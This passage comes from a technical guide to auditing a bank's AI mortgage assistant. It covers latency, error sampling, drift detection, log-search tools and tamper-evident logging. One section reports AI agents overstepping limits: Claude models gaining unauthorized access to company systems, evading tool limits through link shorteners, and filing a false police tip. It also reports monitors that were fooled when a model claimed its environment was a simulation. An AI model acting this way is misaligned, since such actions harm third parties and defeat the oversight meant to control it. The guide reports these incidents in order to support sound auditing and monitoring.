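Server-side and client-side measurements of the time to the first token can differ. A server that counts reasoning tokens as output would record 0.8 seconds in the example, although the customer waited 18.8 seconds for the first word.

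The amount of text in a chunk also varies. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) estimated that GPT-4o mini's responses arrived one token at a time, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's arrived in chunks of about 55 tokens. An auditor therefore cannot compare two suppliers by time per chunk. According to Greptime, the conventions added streaming metrics and the count of reasoning tokens only in version 1.41, so older logs may lack them.

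### Averages, percentiles and the last bin

Suppose 95% of the bank's answers take 4 seconds and 5% take a minute. The average is 6.8 seconds, although no customer waited that long. The median is 4 seconds. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of answers finish, is 60 seconds. At the bank's volume, 5,000 answers a month take a minute, so the bank should track a high percentile as well as the median. It has to calculate the monthly percentile from all the response times that month, because averaging 30 daily percentiles gives a different number.

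OpenTelemetry's metrics store times as a histogram, which counts how many fall into each bin. The recommended boundaries for durations start at 0.01 seconds and double until they reach 81.92. Everything longer goes into one open bin, so an agent that worked for two minutes looks the same as one that got stuck for two hours. The bins below 81.92 seconds are wide too, so an answer that slowed from 5.2 to 10.2 seconds would stay in the same bin.

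The bank can add boundaries for long runs, but the start and end times in the output records are better for an audit because an analyst can use them to calculate any percentile exactly.

### What a change in timing might mean

If the bank's answers suddenly become faster or slower, each of the possible causes below would also show up in another field. Most of the field names come from OpenTelemetry.

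| Possible cause | Effect on timing | Field to check | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | Time per token changes | Returned model; OpenAI's system fingerprint | Server load, batch size, new hardware |
| Cached prompt or answer | First chunk arrives sooner | Input tokens read from cache; the bank's own field for stored answers | Short prompt, idle server |
| Skipped tool call | Total time falls | Tool-call spans and identifiers | Question needed no lookup; tool became faster |
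| Changed reasoning budget | First chunk arrives sooner or later, at the same time per token | Reasoning output tokens | Easier or harder questions, longer queue |

A swapped model is the hardest to confirm, because the model name returned with a response is only the supplier's label. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a supplier could secretly substitute a cheaper model and that customers normally see only text and sometimes token probabilities. It evaluates tests based on the model's outputs, as does *API-TAIL* (2026), which looks for individual answers that would be unusually unlikely from the advertised model.

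Response time is weak evidence that a supplier has swapped models, but it does not rely on the supplier's label for the model. If the supplier sent a tenth of requests to a model that was twice as fast, the average time per token would fall by only 5%, but a plot of the time per token for each answer might show two separate clusters.

Speed also varies for reasons unrelated to the model's identity. Processing more requests in one batch can slow all of them. Some servers use speculative decoding, in which a method that takes less compute predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them, so predictable text comes out faster. OpenAI's "auto" service setting uses a customer's credits for one tier of service until they run out, so the speed could change partway through a month, which makes the service tier worth logging too.

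"Cached" can mean two things. A supplier may reuse its processing of a prompt's opening, such as the bank's standing instructions, and still generate a new answer, which is harmless. The bank's software might instead return a stored answer to a similar question, which could contain last week's interest rate. OpenTelemetry's count of cached input tokens covers reused prompts, but its list of attributes has no field for a stored answer or for the requested reasoning effort, so the bank would need to add both.

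The March incident shows that a faster answer can be worse. Under the old five-second limit for tools, an affordability check that never replied would have brought the total response time to 7.36 seconds instead of 3.36. A chart of response times would therefore have shown the engineer's change as an improvement.

Before suspecting any of these causes, an analyst should compare response times for answers with similar prompt lengths, output lengths and times of day. If the change disappears, the customers' questions or the server's load probably explain it.

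### Whether long reasoning signals an error

Unusually long reasoning might mean that a question is too hard for the model. If so, auditors could use the number of reasoning tokens as a simple warning sign, without asking the model for its confidence.

Many studies find that models reason at greater length when their answers are wrong. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek R1's reasoning averaged 8,118 characters when its answer to a medical question was wrong and 3,648 when it was right. The reported statistics imply only about seven wrong answers, however. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern in nearly all the models it examined. The pattern held well below the length at which the software cut answers off, so truncation cannot be the only cause.

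Hard questions explain part of the gap, because they lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. Comparing several answers to the same question removes that effect. *ShorterBetter* (2025) generated ten answers to each of 150 maths problems with two small models and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. The wrong answers were on average 5,541 tokens longer for one model and 5,910 for the other.

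Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, drew 16 answers to each of 500 maths problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Among the problems that had both right and wrong answers, ranking each problem's answers from shortest to longest gave an AUROC of 0.715 on the 31 competition problems and 0.636 on the 96 school word problems.

Mallappa also tested a published confidence score, which averages a measure of token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. Its AUROC was 0.585 and 0.625, but after correcting for length it fell to 0.486 and 0.520, no better than chance. The score was mostly measuring length, because a longer answer gives the average more opportunities to dip. A bank that logged both this score and the token count might mistake them for two independent warnings.

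Very short reasoning can be a bad sign too. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) both report that accuracy tends to rise with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then fall.

The strength of the signal depends heavily on the model. Zhai and colleagues collected 450 answers to competition maths problems from each of four models and sorted each model's answers into tenths by length:

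| Model | Accuracy in the best tenth | Accuracy in the longest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 91% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100% | 84% |

For Qwen3, the longest tenth of answers was more accurate than any of the six tenths before it, but each tenth has only 45 answers, and the comparison mixes easy and hard problems. Length might also mean little for some models, because much of it seems unnecessary for reaching the answer. When Zhai and colleagues cut correct reasoning short and forced an answer, the models could on average do without 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and question set.

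The link between length and accuracy also depends on the task. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found no clear link on questions that mainly tested visual perception, but wrong answers were generally longer on questions that required reasoning. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length mattered mostly for questions that a model could solve some of the time and made little difference on the easiest and hardest ones.

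In contrast, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found some evidence that longer reasoning goes with better answers. It had models identify causes and effects in documents and scored them on a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 when its reasoning was in the shortest quarter and 0.58 when it was in the longest. Most of the other models also scored slightly higher when they reasoned for longer, but the correlation was statistically significant for only two models, and weak for both. This task is arguably closer to the mortgage assistant's work than competition maths is.

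Researchers also disagree about whether the signal in response length comes from training models to reason. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites work by Devic and others in which length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models. Althoubi ran the same Qwen models with reasoning switched on and off and found no such difference on open-ended maths. Althoubi's highest AUROC for length, 0.965 on one question set, came from a model without reasoning training. Althoubi concludes that the results conflict because of differences in answer format, such as multiple choice or open-ended.

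So length can help the bank choose which answers to review, but it cannot show whether a particular answer is wrong. *U-Space* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion because the lengths of right and wrong answers overlap substantially. Suppose 5,000 of the bank's 100,000 answers are wrong, and the 10,000 with the longest reasoning include 1,500 of those errors. Reviewing these 10,000 would find three times as many errors as reviewing a random 10,000, but 85% of the reviewed answers would be correct and 3,500 errors would be missed.

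The bank should use token counts rather than seconds for this, because a busy server adds time without adding reasoning. It should also recheck the relationship whenever the model changes, since developers now train some models to reason more briefly.

### What timing reveals to outsiders

Encryption hides the text of a streamed answer, but not the size or arrival time of each encrypted packet. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can observe both. McDonald and Bar Or at Microsoft tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. They trained classifiers on encrypted traffic from 28 models to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from a large set of unrelated questions.

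The classifiers worked well for most models, and packet sizes were generally more informative than timing. McDonald and Bar Or then projected the results to a setting where only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic. For 17 of the 28 models, a classifier could find a fifth of those conversations without a false alarm. The projection is based on one topic and a limited test set, so real traffic might be harder to classify. The risk for a bank would be that an observer could learn that a customer had asked about missed payments.

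The researchers began notifying suppliers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced protections by October, while some other suppliers declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed response to disguise its size, and Mistral does something similar (Microsoft, 2025). Suppliers can also send tokens in larger groups or mix in dummy packets.

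None of these remedies removed the leak completely. In a test on one model, adding random text lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft nevertheless considers the remaining leak on Azure too small to be a practical risk. An operator can turn off streaming, but customers in the earlier example would then wait 8.8 seconds for the first word instead of 0.8.

The bank's own log can create a similar problem. If it stores the size and arrival time of every chunk, an engineer without access to transcripts might still be able to infer what customers asked about. The time to first chunk, the total time and the token counts are enough for most investigations, and engineers can record individual chunks briefly when looking for a fault.

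## From log records to audit findings

An audit finding is a statement about how an assistant behaved over some period, such as "About 5% of May's answers were wrong", backed by evidence that someone else can check. Nobody at the bank can read all 100,000 answers from May, so the auditor has to base the finding on a few thousand of them. The finding can be badly wrong if the auditor picks them in the most convenient way.

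### Errors among the unflagged answers

The convenient way to estimate the error rate is to use the flagged answers, because staff have already read them. Suppose the software flagged 4,000 answers in May and loan officers found 1,200 of them wrong, which gives the flag a precision of 30%. (All the bank's figures are invented.) An auditor would report an error rate of 1.2% for all answers by counting only these errors, or 30% by assuming that the flagged answers were typical.

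The true rate depends mostly on the 96,000 answers that nobody read. The auditor draws 1,000 of them at random, and underwriters find 40 errors, or 4%. At that rate the 96,000 contain about 3,840 errors. The overall error rate is therefore about 5%, and the flag's recall is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1{,}200}{1{,}200 + 3{,}840} \approx 24\%$$

Another random sample might have contained 30 errors or 50. The 4% error rate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the flag missed between 2,700 and 5,000 errors, and its recall is between roughly 19% and 31%. Reviewing 4,000 unflagged answers instead of 1,000 would narrow that range to about 21% to 27%, but at five minutes each it would take 333 hours instead of 83. The bank probably doesn't need the extra precision, since a flag that misses more than two-thirds of errors needs fixing.

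Random samples are weak evidence about rare failures. If none of the 1,000 answers reveals another customer's income, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, or nearly 300 of the 96,000. (By the rule of three, if a random sample of $n$ contains no cases, the 95% upper limit on the true share is about $3/n$.) For a failure that serious, the bank also needs a targeted search, such as one for account numbers that don't belong to the customer in the conversation.

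### Sampling by confidence band

The auditor can often get more from the same 1,000 reviews by dividing the unflagged answers into bands by confidence and drawing a random sample from each. If band $h$ has $N_h$ answers, and underwriters find $e_h$ errors among the $n_h$ they review, the estimated total is

$$\hat{E} = \sum_h N_h \times \frac{e_h}{n_h}$$

| Stated confidence | Unflagged answers | Reviewed | Wrong | Estimated errors in the band |
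|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79% | 6,000 | 120 | 18 | 900 |
| 80–89% | 15,000 | 250 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 90–100% | 75,000 | 630 | 15 | 1,790 |

The estimated total is about 3,890 errors, close to the estimate from the simple random sample, with a slightly smaller margin of error (about 1,100 errors instead of 1,170). The results must be weighted because the auditor deliberately oversampled the less confident bands. Underwriters found 53 errors in 1,000 reviews, and applying that 5.3% rate to all 96,000 answers would overestimate the total at almost 5,100.

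The top band has the most reliable answers, with an error rate of only 2.4%, but it contains almost half of the missed errors because it has 75,000 answers. An auditor who skipped it to concentrate on doubtful cases would find 2,100 missed errors and estimate recall at 36%. No later calculation could correct that estimate, because weighting cannot account for answers that had no chance of being selected.

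The top band should also get the most reviews. Splitting the 1,000 reviews equally among the three bands would raise the margin of error to about 1,320, which is larger than it would be without bands. Some models, such as GPT-5.6-sol in Sánchez's financial-document test, put nearly everything in the top band.

The same reviews can serve to refit the confidence correction, provided the bank stores each answer's chance of selection with the verdict.

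### Correcting a judge model's error count

A judge model can read all 100,000 answers. Suppose it marks 7.0% of them as wrong. The bank can't report that as the error rate, because some of those 7,000 answers are correct and the judge will have missed some errors.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human verdicts to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. The estimate is

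$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of answers the judge marked, $n$ is the size of a random sample that people also marked, $f$ is 1 if the judge calls an answer wrong, and $y$ is 1 if people do. On 1,000 randomly drawn answers, the judge calls 7.2% wrong and underwriters call 5.1% wrong. The judge's count is therefore about 2.1 points too high, and the corrected estimate is

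$$7.0\% - (7.2\% - 5.1\%) = 4.9\%$$

The result is a little below the underwriters' 5.1% because the sample seems, by chance, to have been slightly worse than the month as a whole. The judge objected to a larger share of the outputs in the sample than in the full month.

The judge's usefulness depends on how often it agrees with the underwriters about individual answers. Suppose both mark the same 42 answers wrong, the judge alone marks another 30 wrong, and the underwriters alone mark another 9 wrong. The margin of error is then about 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the underwriters' verdicts alone. That is a small improvement for 100,000 judge calls, and about 230 more human reviews would achieve the same.

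A refinement called PPI++, also from 2023, gets more out of the same data by giving the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y}_n - \lambda\,(\bar{f}_n - \bar{f}_N)$$

Here $\bar{y}_n$ and $\bar{f}_n$ are the underwriters' and the judge's rates on the sample, and $\bar{f}_N$ is the judge's rate on everything. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For the bank's data the best value is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 5.0% and a margin of 1.0 point. Without a judge, the bank would have needed about 1,800 human reviews to get the same margin.

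The correction works for the overall error rate but not for individual answers. Underwriters agreed that 42 of the 72 sampled answers the judge called wrong were wrong, so about 2,900 of the 7,000 answers it called wrong in the full month are probably fine, but the bank can't tell which without reading them. The correction may also fail for a subgroup. If the judge is much too strict about self-employed applicants and slightly too lenient about everyone else, the bank needs a separate human-reviewed sample for each group. It also needs a new sample whenever it changes the judge model or its prompt.

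A judge can also repeat the mistakes of the model it is judging. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security tests. The company later tried monitors that check a model's reasoning for sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most, because Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. This is another reason to give the bank's judge the lending policy and the affordability result rather than the assistant's explanation of its advice.

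### Testing for drift

Drift is a change over time in the assistant's behaviour or in the questions it receives. Suppose the software escalated 1,000 of the bank's 25,000 answers last week (4.0%) and 1,150 of 25,000 this week (4.6%). To check whether chance could explain the rise, an analyst divides the difference by its expected random variation:

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} = \frac{0.046 - 0.040}{\sqrt{0.043 \times 0.957 \times \frac{2}{25{,}000}}} \approx 3.3$$

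where $\bar{p}$ is the rate for both weeks together. If nothing had changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur about once in 1,000 comparisons.

That calculation wrongly treats the 25,000 answers as independent. One confused customer may ask eight questions and set off eight flags. If such clusters double the random variance, $z$ falls to 2.3, and chance would produce a difference this large about once in 50 comparisons. The analyst can avoid the problem by counting conversations instead of answers, or by checking how much the rate usually varies from week to week.

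Confidently wrong answers raise no flags, so the bank should run the same test on the error rate from its random samples. These samples are much smaller, so the test will detect only large changes. With 1,000 reviews a month, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% gives a $z$ of only about 1.

### Finding the cause

The test establishes that the rate probably changed but not why. To find the cause, the analyst splits the week's answers by each field that could have affected them:

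- the returned model, and the platform through which the supplier served it
- the versions of the configuration, system prompt and lending policy
- the versions of the confidence prompt, the confidence correction, the escalation threshold and any classifier that raises flags
- the version and status of each tool
- the type of question and the group of customers

Splitting this week's answers by system prompt might give the following result:

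| System prompt | Answers | Escalated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| sp-34 (old) | 20,000 | 800 | 4.0% |
| sp-35 (new) | 5,000 | 350 | 7.0% |

All of the rise is in answers under the new prompt, so the prompt is the most likely cause. But if engineers released it first to customers on the mobile app, the rise might be due to those customers rather than the prompt. Engineers can rule this out by using a feature flag to assign customers to the new prompt at random. If they changed the prompt and the confidence question on the same day for the same customers, auditors can't separate the two effects using the log, and somebody has to test the changes one at a time.

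An assistant's overall escalation rate can rise because the mix of users has changed, even if the assistant has not. Suppose it escalates 3% of questions from salaried applicants and 10% of those from the self-employed. If the self-employed share of questions grew from 14% to 23%, perhaps after an advertising campaign, the overall rate would rise from 4.0% to 4.6% even though neither group's rate changed.

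An analyst who tests 100 combinations of field and customer group every week, and investigates whenever chance would produce the result less than 5% of the time, will have about five false alarms a week. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The bank's rise, with a $z$ of 3.3, passes if the analyst runs 20 tests, where the threshold is about 3.0, but not if the analyst runs 100, where it is about 3.5.

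This correction is strict and will miss some real changes. A bank could instead name two or three main measures in advance, test those strictly, and treat any other apparent change as a lead to check against the following week's data. A chance result will usually disappear in the new data, but a faulty prompt will keep producing escalations until someone withdraws it.

### Tools that read logs at scale

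All of this assumes that the auditor knows what to count. Before the March complaint, nobody at the bank would have thought to count answers that recommend a mortgage after a failed affordability check.

Clio, a tool Anthropic described in a 2024 paper by Tamkin and colleagues, finds patterns that nobody has specified in advance. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then converts each summary into a list of numbers, uses the numbers to group similar summaries, and has a model name the groups and arrange them in a hierarchy. In a test on about 19,500 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

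That figure covers only topics. It isn't evidence that Clio could tell suitable mortgage advice from unsuitable advice, which is a much harder judgement. Clio also withholds groups with too few users to protect privacy, so a fault that affected 20 customers a month might never appear in its results.

Docent, which the research lab Transluce released in 2025, is better suited to checking a specific suspicion. The user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, such as "the assistant recommends a loan although a lookup failed", and a language model searches the transcripts for it and groups the matches. Transluce designed Docent mainly for long agent transcripts.

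A newer tool, Anthropic Insights, lets outside researchers study Claude conversation data by submitting questions. According to Anthropic, partners first ran their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and could revise those questions before the tool processed any Claude user's data. A bank could have its analysts test their questions on invented conversations, so that they can correct mistakes before anyone uses customers' records.

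A developer's accuracy figure for a tool is a poor guide to the tool's accuracy on a different question, so the bank has to measure accuracy for each search. Sometimes the log already contains known cases to test the tool against. In the earlier example, 370 answers contained both a promise to pass the case to a colleague and a matching handover call. If a search for such promises returns 333 of the 370, its recall is about 90%. If the log has no such cases, underwriters can label a random sample and compare their labels with the tool's.

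### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Suppliers publish few detailed accounts of how they traced a fault in a deployed model. One is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which explains why Claude's answers got worse for some users in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Requests or models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
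| A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler error sometimes removed the most probable token | 25 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 and 12 September |

Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jumped the same day. Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because it had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes.

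Engineers also struggled to get clear evidence of the problem. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when they can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. The company's regular evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. With the compiler error, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

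An average error rate would have hidden the misrouted requests for most of August. Suppose that Sonnet 4 normally got 5% of answers wrong, but 15% when requests were misrouted (invented figures, since Anthropic gives none). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate would be 5.08%. No sample of a practical size would detect that increase. If the log had included a field for server type, an engineer could have reviewed 200 misrouted answers and found about 30 errors, where 10 would be normal.

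About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too, so some users got a string of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. This kind of clustering makes a simple drift test unreliable.

An operator such as the bank would have had less information than Anthropic. Its records would have shown the same model name before and during the fault, with no field for which of the supplier's servers handled each request. The platform name would have been more useful, because misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An operator that bought Claude through two platforms and recorded which one answered each request could have compared them.

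The stray Thai characters were the easiest of the three to find. A one-line search of stored English answers would have revealed them, and Anthropic has since added a similar test to its release process. An operator that stored only hashes of its answers could not have run that search.

Suppliers' notices belong in the operator's records as well. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, added Opus 3 to the affected models only on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September. An operator using Opus 3 that checked the page on 11 September would have ruled out the supplier as a cause.

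Anthropic says it will now run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, use evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and build tools to investigate complaints without exposing users' conversations.

### The unintended actions of 2026

An audit of an assistant that only answers questions mostly checks the quality of its text. Agents that browse websites and call tools can also take actions that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world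 impact to be minimal.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the form's name and contact fields empty.

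Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). (Anthropic's report gives 8 October.) The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police, so faster detection would have helped much more than faster reporting.

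Anthropic and the police both had records of the event throughout, but neither had looked for such a case. Anthropic could later quote the message and the instructions the model had received. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police, once they knew of the event, found the submission in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. The two records confirm each other, so together they are better evidence than either would be alone.

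The instructions help explain why a check for broken rules could have missed the form submission. According to ABC News, they barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to submit a form. A monitor that compared each action with that list would have found no clear violation, because the gap was in the rules themselves.

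Anthropic's September assessment of the security-test incidents describes two rounds of transcript searches. In the first, Anthropic used a model to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests that could have involved internet access, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first round missed it because the list of transcripts to search was incomplete, so a more accurate model would not have helped.

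The second round covered about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse.

Finding all four is encouraging but limited evidence of high recall. A scan that caught half of such incidents would catch all four about one time in 16, and incidents that an earlier search has found are probably easier to find than others. Random sampling could not settle the question either. If an auditor read 3,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside and found nothing, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 470,000 cases. For events this rare, the auditor can plant realistic examples in the data and count how many the scan catches.

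The false tip came to light after that assessment but does not contradict it. Anthropic had reported no other cases of similar or worse severity, and it considers the October cases significantly less severe. The September finding did not rule out less severe unintended actions. An audit finding should therefore state what the search was for as well as how many records it covered.

The assessment is also relevant to how far an auditor can trust what a model writes about itself. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Its evidence was that Claude kept writing this in its reasoning. In September, the company wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

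Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in a stored transcript, edited the evidence to make the environment look more real, and checked whether its actions changed. After these edits, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its answers to follow-up questions were inconsistent. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the reply.

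An investigator could use the same method on the mortgage assistant by rerunning the March conversation 50 times with the affordability check timing out and 50 times with it working, then comparing the advice and the stated confidence. If confidence stayed near 90% in both sets, the investigator would know that it did not reflect whether the check had run. The investigator would need the complete inputs, tool results and settings, and the supplier would still have to offer the same model.

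Anthropic has since tightened its live monitoring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access, and then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny reports that the company built tooling for the October cases that blocked all of them in tests. As with the four incidents, success on known cases is a minimum requirement, and the recall on new kinds of action is still unknown.

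If a bank's assistant can take actions as well as answer questions, the bank can list every tool call that changes something outside the assistant, such as submitting a form, sending an email or editing a customer record, whether or not the call broke a rule. This takes less work than scanning for every kind of misconduct. If there are 40 such calls a week among 25,000 answers, a member of staff can read them all.

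## Proving that a log is complete and unaltered

The auditors depend on a log stored by the bank they are auditing. If someone at the bank changed the status of March's failed affordability check from "timeout" to "ok" in July, before the auditors saw the log, nobody could detect the edit from the sample record. The auditors would then probably blame the model for a mistake that began with a slow lookup.

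| Threat | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a record later | "timeout" becomes "ok" | Hash chain or Merkle tree, with the latest hash lodged outside the bank |
| Someone deletes a record | The March answer disappears | The same |
| Nobody writes the record | The database crashes just after the answer goes out | Saving the record before sending the answer; sequence numbers |
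| The bank writes a false or selective log | It leaves out embarrassing answers | Comparison with a record that somebody else writes |

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called its hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each record stores a hash of its own contents joined to the previous record's hash:

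$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the content of record $i$ and $\|$ means joining two texts. The first record uses a fixed starting value. Here are three records, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_rates: ok | START | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | check_affordability: timeout | 7c1e | b94a | e35d |
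| 3 | answer sent | b94a | 20f6 | 8a07 |

If someone changes "timeout" to "ok" in record 2, the record no longer hashes to b94a. Record 3's hash depends on record 2's, so it and every later hash in the log will also fail to match. An auditor who recalculates the chain from the start will find the first mismatch at record 2.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a log for machines that an intruder might take over. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explains how the log combines a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The machine authenticates each entry with the current key, then replaces that key with its hash and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine in July gets only the current key and cannot forge entries from March, but entries written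 after the takeover are unprotected. The intruder can also delete old entries, though a trusted computer that knows the first key will detect the deletion when the machine next connects to it.

The bank's own administrators can easily get around an ordinary chain by editing a record and recalculating every later hash. Rebuilding a month of the bank's records would take about four seconds at the recording speed that *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) measured for a small logging library. Administrators can also cut off the end of the log, because the shorter chain is still valid. The last record can even be edited without recalculating any hashes, because no record follows it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log, and the chain alone exposed all of them except the edit to the final entry.

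The remedy is to store the latest hash where the administrators cannot change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, suggests cloud storage that blocks changes, or a public log. The bank could also email the hash to its outside auditor every hour. Any edit to records older than the last email would then produce a hash that does not match the auditor's copy.

### Merkle trees

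An auditor using an ordinary chain needs every link between a record and a lodged hash to check one against the other. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs far fewer hashes. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left at the top, which Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* calls the tree head hash. Changing any record changes every hash above it, including the tree head hash.

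Suppose the bank has lodged the top hash for March's 100,000 records. To prove that the disputed record belongs to that set, it gives the auditor the record and 17 hashes, one for each level of the tree ($2^{17} = 131{,}072$, the first power of two above 100,000). The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 17, combines that result with the next, and so on, then compares the final hash with the lodged one. The proof takes 544 bytes and exposes no other customer's conversation.

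In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach used a tree of this kind for logs whose keeper might be dishonest from the start. Their prototype could prove that an event belonged to a log of 80 million events with about 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. It could also prove that a later version of the log still contained everything in an earlier one. These proofs help only if somebody asks for them, because a keeper who knows that nobody will check a particular top hash can alter the records under it without being caught.

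Another feature of their design would suit escalation flags. Each point in the tree carries a mark if any record below it has a flag, so the log's keeper can hand over all the flagged records with a proof that none is missing. The bank could use this to prove that its 4,000 flagged answers in May were the only ones. The proof would not show whether the software should have flagged others.

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees in public logs of the certificates that identify websites. When a log's operator accepts a certificate, it signs a promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, and auditors can later detect whether it failed to do so. A bank could similarly give each customer a signed receipt containing the record's hash. If the bank then dropped the record, a customer with a receipt could prove that it had existed.

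### The cost for language-model logs

Ojewale and colleagues built their sample software around a hash chain. The software appends each event to a text file as one line of JSON, with the previous hash and its own, and starts the chain from the word "GENESIS". A checking program recalculates the chain and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch occurs. The researchers write that replaying the chain can show that nobody has truncated the log, but it can reveal a missing end only if someone has stored a hash from the missing part elsewhere. They mention outside timestamping as an option. They call the overhead "modest" but give no measurement.

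Nakrani's tamper-evident logging library took 22 microseconds to record an event, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding it to an unprotected list. The library checked a chain of 100,000 events in 1.2 seconds and caught all 2,000 alterations that Nakrani made in tests. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event with hash chaining, a Merkle tree and signed summaries, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON. Even 48 microseconds is negligible beside the 1.3 seconds that the mortgage assistant's final model call took.

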